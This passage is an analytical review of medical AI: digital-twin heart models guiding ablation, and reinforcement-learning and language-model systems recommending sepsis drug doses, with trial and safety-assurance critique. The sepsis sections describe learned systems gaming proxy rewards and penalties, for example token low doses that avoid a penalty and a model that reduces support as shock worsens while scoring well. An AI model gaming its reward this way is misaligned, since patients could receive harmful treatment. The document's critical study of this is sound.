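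A sale can give a new owner control of the records without a new agreement from each patient. HIPAA allows a healthcare provider to transfer records when it sells itself to another organisation covered by the law. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a US court approved the sale of its business, including customers' genetic data, to a non-profit led by its co-founder. Customers could ask for their data to be deleted but could not vote on the buyer.

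### Keeping the data on the phone

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's records in one place. Each phone improves a copy of the model on its owner's data and sends back only the new settings. If phone k has nₖ readings and produces settings wₖ, the server combines them as

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …).

An intruder who breaks into the server then finds no stored records of meals and sleep times. But someone who compares a phone's update with the previous model can sometimes reconstruct part of the data behind it. Encryption that reveals only the combined updates reduces this risk, as does adding random noise to each update. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially for unusual patients, who contribute few examples.

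Running the finished model on the phone keeps more data private, because the app can colour a food red or green without sending the photograph anywhere. However, coaches and the clinicians who withdraw drugs still need to see glucose, weight and prescriptions. Neither method limits how an employer or insurer uses a result after obtaining it.

Keeping data on phones can also make the programme less safe. A company that sees readings from thousands of patients can notice that one batch of sensors reads low, or that its predictions are getting worse. Both problems are harder to detect from the data on a single phone. A reasonable compromise is to keep food photographs, sleep times and minute-by-minute activity on the phone, and to send clinicians the glucose readings and the sensor's batch number.

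## Heart models that plan the treatment of an arrhythmia

A doctor who burns the wrong piece of heart muscle can't undo it, whereas a patient can ignore bad advice about lunch and an insulin pump can partly make up for a wrong dose at the next reading. In TWIN-VT, a small trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2026, cardiologists at Johns Hopkins University burned targets chosen with a digital model of each patient's heart.

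The patients had ventricular tachycardia (VT), a dangerously fast heartbeat that starts in the heart's lower chambers (the ventricles) and stops them pumping properly. In people who have had a heart attack, the cause is usually the scar it left. Strands of living muscle run through the scar and conduct electricity slowly. An electrical wave can pass along a strand, loop back through the surrounding muscle and enter the strand again, causing a heartbeat each time it completes the loop.

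Slow conduction is dangerous because it gives heart muscle time to recover from one beat before the wave comes around again. Suppose a loop is 6 cm long and the muscle needs 0.25 seconds to recover. A wave moving at 60 cm per second returns to its starting point after 0.1 seconds and dies out because the muscle there can't respond yet. At 20 cm per second, it returns after 0.3 seconds and keeps circling, producing 200 beats a minute.

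In ablation, a doctor threads a catheter into the heart and burns the strand to break the loop. Finding the strand is the hard part. Ideally the doctor triggers the VT and traces the loop while the VT lasts, but the patient's blood pressure often falls too low for this. The procedure can take hours, and in recent large trials VT came back in 31% to 48% of patients.

### From a scan to a list of targets

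*Personalized Heart Digital Twins Detect Substrate Abnormalities in Scar-Dependent Ventricular Tachycardia* (Waight, Prakosa and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Johns Hopkins method was used on 18 patients in London. The patient first has an MRI scan with gadolinium, a contrast agent that makes scar look bright. Software sorts the heart muscle by brightness into healthy tissue, dense scar and a border zone between the two. It then builds a mesh of about four million points, roughly 0.4 mm apart, and gives each point electrical properties. Dense scar does not conduct, while the border zone conducts slowly and takes longer to recover.

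A computer works out how a wave spreads through this mesh by solving an equation of the form

∂V/∂t = ∇·(D∇V) − I/C,

where V is the voltage across the cell membrane at each point, D is how easily current spreads to neighbouring cells, I is the current through the cell's own membrane and C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge. The first term passes the wave along and the second makes each cell fire and recover.

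The modellers then try to start an arrhythmia. They stimulate the virtual heart from seven places with six regular beats and a few early ones, much as a doctor does with a catheter. If a wave keeps circling, they look for the strand of tissue that sustains it and place virtual burns across that strand. Each burn has a radius of 3.5 mm, and they assume it goes all the way through the heart wall.

Each burn leaves a new scar that waves can circle. The modellers therefore test the burned virtual heart again, add burns for any new circuit, and repeat until they can't start an arrhythmia. In the London patients, the models predicted an average of 3.5 circuits in the original scar and another 1.7 that appeared only after the first burns. The team can export the final list of targets to the navigation system that shows the doctor where the catheter is.

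This method uses physical equations to predict the effect of each burn, so it avoids the confounding that distorted the glucose networks' predictions. Its inputs are a bigger worry, because the scan supplies the patient's anatomy and scar but the electrical values come from earlier laboratory studies. The London models also left out heart-rhythm drugs and anaesthesia, which can change whether a circuit runs.

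The scar's outline depends on a brightness cut-off, typically half that of the brightest scar. If the brightest point measures 1,000, the cut-off is 500, so a strip at 550 counts as dense scar and blocks the wave. If noise raises the brightest point to 1,200, the cut-off rises to 600, the same strip becomes border zone, and the model may gain a circuit that the patient doesn't have. *Accounting for uncertainty in computational models of ventricular tachycardia improves ablation guidance* proposes simulating several versions of the scar and giving the doctor a heatmap that combines the ablation targets from all of them.

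The team builds the model from a single scan, so the model does not meet the National Academies' requirement that a digital twin be updated. The registered Johns Hopkins protocol calls for an MRI 24 hours to 30 days before the ablation. An old scar probably changes little in a month, so the scan's age may not matter much. But every burn during the procedure changes the heart, and the model can only predict those changes because it gets no new data.

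### Ten patients and no control group

Jonathan Chrispin, Adityo Prakosa and colleagues reported the trial in a letter, *Digital Twin-Guided Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia* (2026). The FDA let them test the unapproved technology on ten heart attack survivors at one hospital. Johns Hopkins University's registry entry, *Ablation at Virtual-hEart pRedicted Targets for VT (AVERT-VT)*, lists the same lead investigator, hospital and number of patients, and describes a single-group trial without blinding.

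The entry's main outcome was whether doctors could still provoke VT after the ablation. They couldn't in any of the ten patients, and no complications occurred around the time of the procedure. Conventional ablation can do nearly as well on this measure. It succeeded in 16 of 18 patients in London, where doctors chose targets without seeing the model's. Passing the test doesn't guarantee a cure, since two of the ten Johns Hopkins patients had VT again within a month.

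Follow-up averaged about 13 months. Eight patients had no recurrence and stopped their heart-rhythm drugs. The other two each had only one brief episode, which their implanted defibrillators stopped, and both still take the drugs at lower doses. Smithsonian magazine's *Doctors Used ‘Digital Twins’ of Patients’ Hearts to Fix Their Irregular Heartbeats* reports that the procedure took about 30 minutes instead of the usual three hours, which should reduce the risks of long sedation.

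Ten patients are too few to show that the procedure is safe. If the true complication rate were 26%, a group of ten would still have no complications about one time in 20.

### Is the success rate 100% or 80%?

The Johns Hopkins University press release *Digital twin hearts deliver 100% success in arrhythmia trial* compares a long-term success rate of 100% with 60% for traditional ablation. It also mentions the two brief episodes. The 100% figure counts everyone who was free of arrhythmia at the end of follow-up, while the eight-in-ten figure counts only those who had no episode after the procedure.

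Disregarding recurrences in the first few weeks is defensible, because fresh burns can irritate the muscle around them until it heals. But epocrates' *Digital twin heart shows promising results in arrhythmia ablation* (2026) reports that the early recurrences resolved after doctors adjusted the patients' therapy, so the ablation may not fully explain the later results. The 60% success rate for ordinary ablation corresponds to a recurrence rate of about 40%. Unless that rate also leaves out early episodes, eight in ten is the fairer number to compare with the 60%.

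For 8 successes in 10, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%, which includes 60%. If the true success rate were 60%, the chance of eight or more successes would be

45 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4² + 10 × 0.6⁹ × 0.4 + 0.6¹⁰ = 0.17,

or about one in six. For 10 successes in 10, the interval would start at 69%, and the chance of getting that result with a true rate of 60% would be only 0.6¹⁰, or 1 in 165. So whether the trial seems to beat ordinary ablation depends on how one counts two patients.

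Even a larger group would need a proper comparison, because the 60% comes from other patients at other hospitals. According to its registry entry, the trial also excludes people who can't have an MRI or whose kidneys are too weak for the contrast agent, and those who remain might do better than average with any treatment. Babak Nazer, a cardiologist at the University of Washington who wasn't involved, told Science News that larger studies will show whether the method is "a game-changer or a physiologically elegant widget".

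A related method, ablation guided by CT scans, has been tested in a randomised trial at 14 European centres. IHU Liryc (2026), a French heart institute, reports that the guided procedures were shorter and simpler. The trial's registry entry, copied on trials.co as *Computed Tomography-Guided Catheter Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia (InEurHeart)*, describes the guide as a 3D model of the patient's anatomy with targets marked on it. The trial supports the claim that planning from images saves time, but it doesn't show that simulating the arrhythmia improves the choice of targets.

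### Where the London models were wrong

The London patients provide a better test of the models' accuracy, because doctors and modellers worked separately and neither group knew the other's results. Waight, Prakosa and colleagues (2025), in *Heart Digital Twins Predict Features of Invasive Reentrant Circuits and Ablation Lesions*, compared the models' targets with the critical sites that doctors found during ordinary ablation. Cardiologists divide the left ventricle into 17 standard segments, which makes 306 segments in 18 hearts. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

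| | Doctors found a critical site | Doctors found none |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a target | 13 | 47 |
| Model predicted no target | 3 | 243 |

The models found 13 of the 16 critical sites, or 81%. When a model predicted no target in a segment, it was right 98.8% of the time. Because critical sites are rare, a model that never predicted a target would still have been right 95% of the time.

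The 47 unconfirmed targets are hard to interpret because doctors found the electrical signal that marks a critical strand in only 16 of the 43 VTs they provoked. They also stimulated the heart from fewer places than the modellers did, and reached its outer surface in only five patients, although the models placed over 40% of circuits there. Waight and colleagues therefore suspect that some of the unconfirmed targets are real circuits that could cause VT later. In an earlier study with similar models, VT returned in three patients at places the models had predicted.

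The models may also predict too many circuits. All 18 produced VT, including those of three patients in whom doctors couldn't provoke it. The London data can't show whether they do, because the doctors didn't set out to burn the extra targets. In TWIN-VT doctors did burn the model's targets, but the trial had no control group, so nobody can tell which burns helped.

The London figures give little support to Chrispin's suggestion, made to AP, that aiming at specific areas may let cardiologists burn less tissue. The models' targets covered an average of 10.9 cm² per patient and the doctors burned 11.5 cm², with an overlap of 5.1 cm². Burning the models' targets instead of the doctors' would have reduced the burned area by about 5%. Burning both would have increased it by about half, to 17.3 cm².

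### What the cardiologist can still check

AP reported that cardiologists in TWIN-VT aimed only at the model's targets instead of searching for their own. According to an earlier copy of the registry entry, Johns Hopkins University's *Ablation at Virtual-hEart pRedicted Targets for VT*, the doctor merges the model's targets with the navigation map, tries to provoke VT, moves the catheter to each target and burns it, then confirms that the burn marker coincides with the target.

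That last step checks only whether the doctor followed the plan, not whether the plan or the map was right. In London, an expert aligned each model with the navigation map by hand, using landmarks such as the outlet of the left ventricle. If the alignment is off by 5 mm, a burn with a radius of 3.5 mm misses the intended point, but the marker and the target still coincide on the screen because both have shifted together.

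The doctor could also check the electrical signal at each target before burning it. In the first London study, signals were abnormal at 45.5% of the points inside the predicted areas and at 32.2% of the points outside them. An abnormal signal therefore only weakly confirms a target, and a doctor who skipped every point with a normal signal would skip more than half of the plan.

If the doctor can provoke VT before the first burn, a better check would be whether its electrocardiogram (ECG) resembles that of one of the simulated circuits. *Accounting for uncertainty in computational models of ventricular tachycardia improves ablation guidance* found close agreement between simulated and real ECGs, provided that the simulations allowed for different versions of the scar. A poor match would be a good reason to go back to searching by hand.

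Trying to trigger the arrhythmia again at the end of the procedure is the most independent check, because it doesn't rely on the model. While the patient is still on the table, it can reveal a circuit that the plan missed, but it can't show whether any of the burns were unnecessary.

A doctor who carries out the plan still provides some oversight, because they can refuse a target that looks dangerous, control the power of each burn and stop if the patient deteriorates. But they have little basis for judging whether a target is the right one, and choosing the targets was the main decision. In London, the modellers chose them by looking at the simulated circuit and deciding where to cut it, which Waight and colleagues call subjective. If TWIN-VT worked the same way, the choice of what to burn passed from the cardiologist to the modelling team as much as to software.

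Much of the time saved presumably comes from skipping the search for targets, but that search was also the only independent check on the model's targets before the doctor started burning tissue. Hospitals could replace part of that check without lengthening the anaesthesia. In the days or weeks between the scan and the procedure, a second modeller could choose targets from the same scan, and the doctor could see where the two sets of targets differ.

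### How much evidence such a model needs

In 2018 ASME, an American engineering society, published V&V 40, a standard for judging whether a computational model is credible enough for a decision about a medical device. The FDA's 2023 guidance on computational models uses the same approach. It covers models built on physical equations, like these heart models, but not models that only learn patterns from data, like most of the glucose networks.

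The developer first states the question and the model's context of use, then judges model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much weight the model carries compared with other evidence, and decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could cause. Together they make up the model's risk, and a higher risk requires stronger evidence. Neither document sets a universal threshold for that evidence, so developers have to propose and justify their own targets.

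Applied to the heart models, this gives roughly the following:

| Use | Model influence | Harm if the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers compare it with doctors' findings afterwards (London) | None | None to the patient |
| Doctors search as usual and use it as a second opinion | Moderate | An unneeded burn or a missed circuit |
| Doctors burn only its targets (TWIN-VT) | High | The same, with less chance of noticing beforehand |
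| A robot burns its targets without a doctor | Complete | The same, plus injuries that a doctor might have prevented |

The developer gathers this evidence through VVUQ, and also has to show that the tests resemble the real use closely enough to count.

For TWIN-VT this evidence is uneven. The London models ran on openCARP, which is open-source, so outsiders can inspect it. The inputs are weaker, because small changes in the outline of the scar can change the circuits. Lwele and Chikweto (2026) compare eight kinds of cardiovascular model in *Cardiovascular Digital Twins from Physics Based to Data Driven Approaches* and rate the maturity of uncertainty estimates as moderate at best for all of them. The London models matched reality at 13 of 16 critical sites, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 96%. The study tested whether the models could find circuits, but not whether burning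 only their targets cures patients.

This wouldn't justify routine use, but it can justify a small trial. The FDA limited TWIN-VT to ten patients at one hospital, which limited the harm a bad model could do while the team gathered the missing evidence. Patients with implanted defibrillators have further protection. The devices detect VT from the heart's own rhythm, so they still work if the model missed a circuit, but they don't help with an unneeded burn.

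If a robot steered the catheter and burned each target without a doctor, the same heart model would need much stronger evidence, since its output would lead directly to permanent damage. The robot would need an independent way to measure its position, such as live imaging, because the markers on the map can't reveal a misalignment. It would also have to recognise complications, including a punctured heart wall.

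A robot that stops halfway through the procedure may leave the patient with an arrhythmia they didn't have before, because the models predict that the first burns can create new circuits, which later burns are meant to remove. Switching off the heat and having staff shock the heart out of VT may therefore not be enough to make the patient safe, and a cardiologist would have to be ready to finish the procedure.

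The robot could also measure the heart's signals after each burn and use them to correct the model. This would make the model a digital twin in the full sense, but the version used to choose the final burn would differ from the one its developers had validated.

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of procedures cause serious harm, the developers would need about 300 consecutive procedures without serious harm, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. If they changed how the software chose its targets partway through, they would have to show that the earlier procedures still counted as evidence of its safety. Waight and colleagues report that researchers are already exploring machine learning to automate the choice of targets.

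## Sepsis drug doses learned from hospital records

In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London used hospital records to build the AI Clinician, a program that recommends drug doses for people with sepsis in intensive care. Unlike the heart models, it has no equations for how the body works. Its estimates of treatment effects come entirely from records of what doctors did and which patients survived.

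In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure often falls. In septic shock, the most severe form, fluids alone can't restore the pressure. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

Doctors can raise blood pressure with fluids, which fill the blood vessels, or with vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that narrow the vessels. Excess fluid collects in the lungs and other organs, and too much vasopressor can cause bleeding, stroke or organ failure. Traditionally, doctors give fluids first and add a vasopressor if mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) stays below about 65 mmHg.

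Doctors still disagree about the right balance of fluids and vasopressors. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes randomised trials in which patients who got less fluid died about as often as those who got more. In one of these trials, the patients who got less fluid also got vasopressors earlier. A rule that tailors treatment to each patient might do better than one policy for everyone, and the Imperial team hoped to find such a rule in the records.

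### From records to a dosing rule

The team used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. A chess program can learn this way by playing millions of games against itself. Software can't experiment on patients like that, so the AI Clinician learned from 17,083 past admissions in MIMIC-III, a research database from Boston.

The researchers divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks, covering up to 72 hours around the start of sepsis. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the program assigns each block to one of 750 states, which are groups of blocks with similar measurements. The treatment in each block is one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels.

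The software then counted where patients went from each state after each combination. Survival for 90 days earned a reward of +100 and death earned −100. The value of giving treatment a in state s is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

where T is the share of patients who moved to state s′ after that treatment, and V(s′) is the expected final reward from there if every later choice is the best available. The software recalculates these values until they stop changing, then recommends the treatment with the highest Q in each state.

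Suppose doctors gave a low vasopressor dose to 200 patients in the same clinical state. Of these, 120 moved to a state worth 80, 60 stayed in a state worth 50, and 20 died, which counts as −100. The low dose is therefore worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 53. Doctors gave a higher dose to only ten patients, of whom seven improved and three stayed the same. The higher dose is therefore worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71.

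The software would recommend the higher dose. But if that dose also carried a 10% risk of death, there would still be a 35% chance that all ten patients survived. Picking the treatment with the highest estimated value therefore tends to favor treatments given to only a few patients who happened to do well. The Imperial team reduced this problem by allowing only treatments that doctors had chosen fairly often.

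The finished AI Clinician uses the same table of transition probabilities for every patient, so it isn't a digital twin. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In a second database, covering 79,073 admissions across the US, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the AI Clinician would have recommended them 30% of the time.

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) reports that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the AI would have recommended. This is weak evidence that those doses are better, because doctors may depart from the usual doses when a patient is doing badly. Similarly, insulin goes with high glucose in patients' records because doctors give it to patients whose glucose is high.

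### Scoring a rule that no doctor followed

The researchers also used off-policy evaluation to estimate how well the AI Clinician would have performed. Their method, weighted importance sampling, uses past patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's recommendations and gives more weight to those whose treatment was unusual. If doctors would choose a patient's doses only 10% of the time, that patient counts ten times, to represent similar patients who received other doses.

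Suppose that three past patients received exactly what the new rule would have given them:

| Patient | Chance that doctors would choose this treatment | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 4 | Survived (+100) |
| B | 0.10 | 10 | Survived (+100) |
| C | 0.40 | 2.5 | Died (−100) |

The estimated value of the rule is

(4 × 100 + 10 × 100 − 2.5 × 100) / 16.5 = 70.

On this scale, a value of 70 means 15% of patients die. If patient B had died, the estimate would have been −52, or 76% mortality, so one patient's outcome can determine whether the rule looks excellent or terrible.

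Long courses of treatment make matches scarce. The courses in the AI Clinician's data averaged about 14 blocks. If doctors agreed with the rule half the time, independently in each block, one patient in 2¹⁴ = 16,384 would match in all 14, or about one in the whole Boston dataset. In practice, agreement tends to continue from one block to the next, because a stable patient may get the same treatment for days. More patients therefore match, but many of them needed little treatment.

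In the second database, the method estimated the AI Clinician's value at 84.5 and the doctors' at 56.9. If early and late outcomes count equally, these values correspond to mortality of about 8% for the AI Clinician and 22% for the doctors. Such a large improvement is hard to believe, because shifting the balance from fluids towards vasopressors barely changed mortality in the randomised trials that Nguyen and colleagues describe. Tailoring the doses to each patient might help more, but the effect would have to be very large to explain the estimated difference.

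### The 2019 dispute

Jeter and colleagues published a critique in 2019. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) restated and answered the objections in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

The most damaging objection was that a rule of never giving drugs also scored better than the doctors. The developers replied that the method can score this rule only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician doesn't benefit from the same bias, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. But this difference doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's recommendations were typical. If the method can score a no-drug rule above the doctors, a high score alone is poor evidence that a rule is safe.

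Jeter and colleagues asked whether the transition probabilities fitted the data. The developers had simulated 2.5 million courses of treatment under the doctors' usual choices, and 22.47% of the simulated patients died, compared with 22.5% of the real ones. These rates are very close, but the comparison covers only usual care, so it doesn't establish that the model correctly predicts how patients respond to treatment.

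The critics also suggested rewarding the software for restoring blood pressure quickly. The developers preferred 90-day survival because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term have sometimes led to more deaths. Blood pressure would be a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want, and the software could earn it with doses that harm the patient. Survival is a better reward, but the software receives it only once per patient, after an average of about 14 decisions, so it has little information about which decisions mattered.

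In the developers' defence, they called the AI Clinician "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and accepted that four-hour blocks are coarse. They also reported that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, nearly a third, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less.

### Four hazards and 984,269 decision points

Three years later, some of the same researchers worked with safety engineers at the University of York on the most thorough safety study of the AI Clinician. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied a York method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems).

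Developers using AMLAS start from the harm a whole system could do in its real setting and trace each hazard to a requirement that the learned component must meet. They then collect evidence on the training data, the learning process, the finished model and its behaviour once installed. If the model fails a requirement, they change it and test it again.

Doctors on the team defined four hazards, which were giving too little or too much of each treatment. Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, roughly indicates how full the circulation is.

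| Hazardous choice | Decision points where it could arise | Times clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Mean pressure below 55 mmHg, no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B. Mean pressure above 95, maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2,986 (3%) |
| C. Mean pressure and central venous pressure both low, no fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D. Normal mean pressure, high central venous pressure, over 10 litres of fluid already retained, maximum fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

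The team compared these choices with the AI Clinician's at the same points in the records. The team then retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice, after finding that figure by trial and error.

| Who chose the treatment | Unsafe choices | Share of 984,269 decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| AI Clinician retrained with penalties | 18,929 | 1.9% |

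The clinicians' four counts add up to 22,489, possibly because one choice can fit both B and D. The original system made significantly fewer unsafe choices than clinicians in every scenario except C. The statistical test overstates the certainty because it treated all decision points as independent, although many came from the same patients.

Some of the clinicians' "unsafe" choices may also have been right. In scenario A, doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated when the patient was otherwise less sick, which suggests they tolerated it deliberately. Festor and colleagues add that doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages. A lower count of "unsafe" choices is therefore only a rough sign of better treatment.

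### Why the penalties removed so few

Retraining with a penalty removed 1,150 of the original system's 20,079 unsafe choices, or just under 6%. The retrained system made 12% fewer unsafe choices than clinicians did, but about half of that reduction existed before the penalty was added.

One reason is that a penalty only lowers the score of an unsafe choice. The software will still recommend that choice if the estimated improvement in survival outweighs the penalty.

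Grouping patients into states, as the original system did, would weaken the penalty further. Suppose 100 patients share a state and ten of them have a mean pressure below 55. Treating nobody incurs the 30-point penalty for those ten, an average of 3 points per patient across the state. If the records make no treatment look 5 points better than the alternatives, the software will still recommend no treatment for all 100, including those ten.

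A separate filter could have blocked every listed choice, because each can be identified from a few measurements and the proposed dose. The filter would sometimes block a correct treatment, but in decision support it could pass any case it blocks to the doctor without a recommendation. For hazards that experts can define this precisely, a filter is a better safeguard than a penalty. Penalties may still help the software plan ahead, so that the filter has to act for fewer patients.

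The penalty is also a proxy, and software can satisfy it without achieving its purpose. The retrained system recommended low-dose vasopressors more often, which Festor and colleagues suggest may treat low blood pressure that doctors had neglected. But a small dose also avoids the penalty in scenario A, even if it is too small to help. Counting unsafe choices can't show whether the doses are large enough to help, because the count uses the same definition of unsafe as the penalty.

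### Is an estimated value of 99.5 believable?

The 2022 study also estimated the value of each policy from old records. The original AI Clinician scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the clinicians 0.

The main article doesn't state the size of the reward for survival. If it was still +100, with −100 for death, expected mortality is (100 − value) / 200, so a value of 99.5 would mean that one in 400 intensive care patients with sepsis dies. No change in fluids and vasopressors could plausibly lower mortality that far.

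The clinicians' score is wrong on this scale too. A value of 0 means half the patients die, but 18.9% of patients in the 2018 Boston dataset died within 90 days, which corresponds to a value of about 62. Either the scale had changed or the estimates were badly off, so 99.5 can't be read as a survival rate.

The estimate's precision is another warning sign. The researchers recalculated the estimate on 2,000 random resamples of the patients, and the middle half of the results all came to 99.5. We would expect this if nearly all the weight fell on patients who survived. Resampling the same survivors gives the same answer each time, so it can't show that they were unusual.

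The retrained system's score of 90 is lower partly because it includes the penalties. Festor and colleagues conclude that safety improved with little loss of performance. The counts of unsafe choices support a modest improvement on the four hazards, but the scores are too unreliable to show how performance changed.

### A short assurance case

The evidence can be arranged as an assurance case for the limited claim that the retrained AI Clinician is acceptably safe when it recommends doses for adults with sepsis and a doctor approves each one.

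| Supporting claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The developers know the important hazards | Doctors defined four, covering too little and too much of each treatment | Others remain, such as giving fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs |
| The system avoids those hazards | 18,929 unsafe choices, fewer than clinicians made | About one decision in 52 is still unsafe, and nobody set an acceptable rate |
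| The training data suit the purpose | The team tried to exclude patients whose doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment | Some remained, and the 2018 system used laboratory results before doctors would have had them |
| The tests apply to the version in use | The 2022 study describes the same method of extracting data | It has over three times as many decision points as the 2018 admissions could supply in four-hour blocks |
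| Patients do at least as well as under usual care | Estimated values of 99.5 and 90 | The estimates aren't credible, and no patients received the recommended doses |
| Doctors reject bad recommendations | None in this study | Researchers have since examined this with doctors treating a mannequin |
| Patients are safe if the system stops | Doctors already choose doses without it | They need to keep the skill if they come to rely on it |

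The last claim is the strongest, but it holds only for decision support, not for software that controls the drug pumps.

The evidence is too weak to justify showing the software's recommendations to doctors during treatment. It could justify a silent trial, in which the software calculates doses from live data but nobody at the bedside sees them. This would reveal missing measurements and unsafe recommendations without exposing patients to unsafe doses, but it couldn't show whether the recommended doses save lives.

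### Learning from patients whose treatment had stopped

When doctors and a family decide that further treatment would only prolong dying, the doctors may reduce vasopressors and focus on keeping the patient comfortable. Hospital records often show the falling doses but not the decision behind them. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some of these patients remained in their data.

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) shows how this could mislead a newer system. Ren and Liao trained a transformer on MIMIC-III to copy doctors' doses, using the patient's earlier measurements and treatments. They compared it with a system that couldn't see earlier doses and learned partly from estimated outcomes.

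The copying system looked better on standard tests. Its average squared error was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for the other system. Its estimated value was 65.3, compared with 63.4.

The researchers then changed only each patient's lactate, a blood chemical that rises when tissues lack oxygen. Guidelines call for more support as lactate rises. The copying system instead reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high levels, while the other system increased it by about 10%. On records from a newer version of the database, the copying system also recommended less vasopressor for low blood pressure with a fast heartbeat and high lactate than for low blood pressure alone.

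Ren and Liao call this "toxic mimicry" and attribute it to end-of-life care. The explanation is plausible, but the records don't label end-of-life decisions, so they couldn't exclude those patients and check whether the problem disappeared. The two systems also differed in several ways, so it isn't clear which change helped. Whatever the cause, a system that reduces support as shock worsens is dangerous, and this one ranked first on the standard scores.

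Some researchers still use agreement with doctors as a measure of quality. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, penalises treatments unlike those in the records, which addresses the lucky-dose problem. One of his measures is how often the software agrees with doctors in the last few steps of a patient's record, and his method raised this agreement from 75% to 86%. For patients who died, doctors may have been withdrawing treatment during those steps.

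### Language models with a simulated patient

A large language model may have learned that noradrenaline raises blood pressure without being able to predict how much a given dose will help a given patient. Researchers have tried to fix this by connecting the language model to a "world model", which predicts the patient's next state for each possible treatment. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models*, distinguish world models from digital twins, which are meant to be faithful copies of a specific system. A world model instead learns a simplified internal description that is useful for a task.

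In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained such a simulator on sepsis records and let three general-purpose language models query it before choosing doses for 725 past patients. They evaluated these choices with importance sampling and with a doubly robust estimate, which starts from a model's prediction of the outcome and corrects it with the real records.

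| Without → with the simulator | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini-3-Flash | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed sepsis guidelines | 80.6% → 84.1% | 96.4% → 93.6% | 90.6% → 92.1% |
| Extreme overdoses | 2.18% → 2.87% | 2.58% → 2.60% | 1.57% → 1.72% |
| Value, importance sampling | 6.59 → 6.69 | 9.09 → 10.01 | 9.17 → 9.98 |
| Value, doubly robust | 6.13 → 7.61 | 8.17 → 4.05 | 8.32 → 8.78 |

The simulator improved guideline adherence for two models and worsened it for the third, and extreme overdoses became slightly more common for all three. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models relied too heavily on short-term improvements in the simulation. Newer language models might use the simulator better.

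By one estimate, the simulator raised the value of Gemini-3-Flash's decisions by a tenth, but by the other it halved their value. Both estimates cover the same recommendations for the same patients, so a developer could report either result by choosing the estimation method.

Adding a summary of the guidelines helped o3 most, cutting its extreme overdoses to 0.24%. Wu and colleagues then trained a much smaller language model by having it treat the simulated patients. The resulting system, SepsisAgent, followed guidelines 98% of the time, compared with 95% for doctors, and gave extreme overdoses in 0.14% of decisions, compared with 0.19%. Training penalised guideline violations directly but did not use the overdose rate, so the overdose rate is the more informative result. The simulator was trained on ordinary records and tested on how well it forecast them, so the language model may have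 learned wrong treatment effects from it.

The same comparison undermines the 2022 safety result. Under rules derived from Festor and colleagues' scenarios, Wu and colleagues' version of the AI Clinician recommended extreme overdoses in 2.34% of decisions, about 12 times the doctors' rate. The two studies used different databases and different trained versions, so they don't directly contradict each other. But a hospital that retrained the AI Clinician on its own patients couldn't assume that the system would be safer than its doctors.

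### Better estimates, but still no patients

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to make off-policy evaluation easier. A language model trained on doctors' choices gives an exact probability for each of the 25 treatments. The software uses these probabilities to draw a few candidates, and a separate model picks one based on its estimated effect on survival. Because the candidates resemble what doctors do, more of the old records are relevant to the evaluation.

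The system's value, estimated with a doubly robust method, was 0.214 higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), and another estimation method gave a consistent result. This evaluation was more careful than the earlier ones. A doubly robust estimate can be right if either the outcome model or the estimated probabilities of the doctors' choices are right, but both can be wrong if doctors acted on something missing from the records, such as a decision to stop treatment.

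Another language model writes an explanation after the system has chosen the dose. The explanation therefore can't influence the choice, but it also isn't a record of why the system chose that dose. A doctor might find the explanation convincing even when the dose is wrong.

None of these studies gave patients the doses the software recommended. Wanjari states, "we do not test on live patients", and the other researchers also relied on old records and simulations. Nguyen and colleagues describe most of the evidence on individualised fluid treatment as retrospective and call for prospective validation. Hospitals already use software that warns of sepsis, but it doesn't choose doses.

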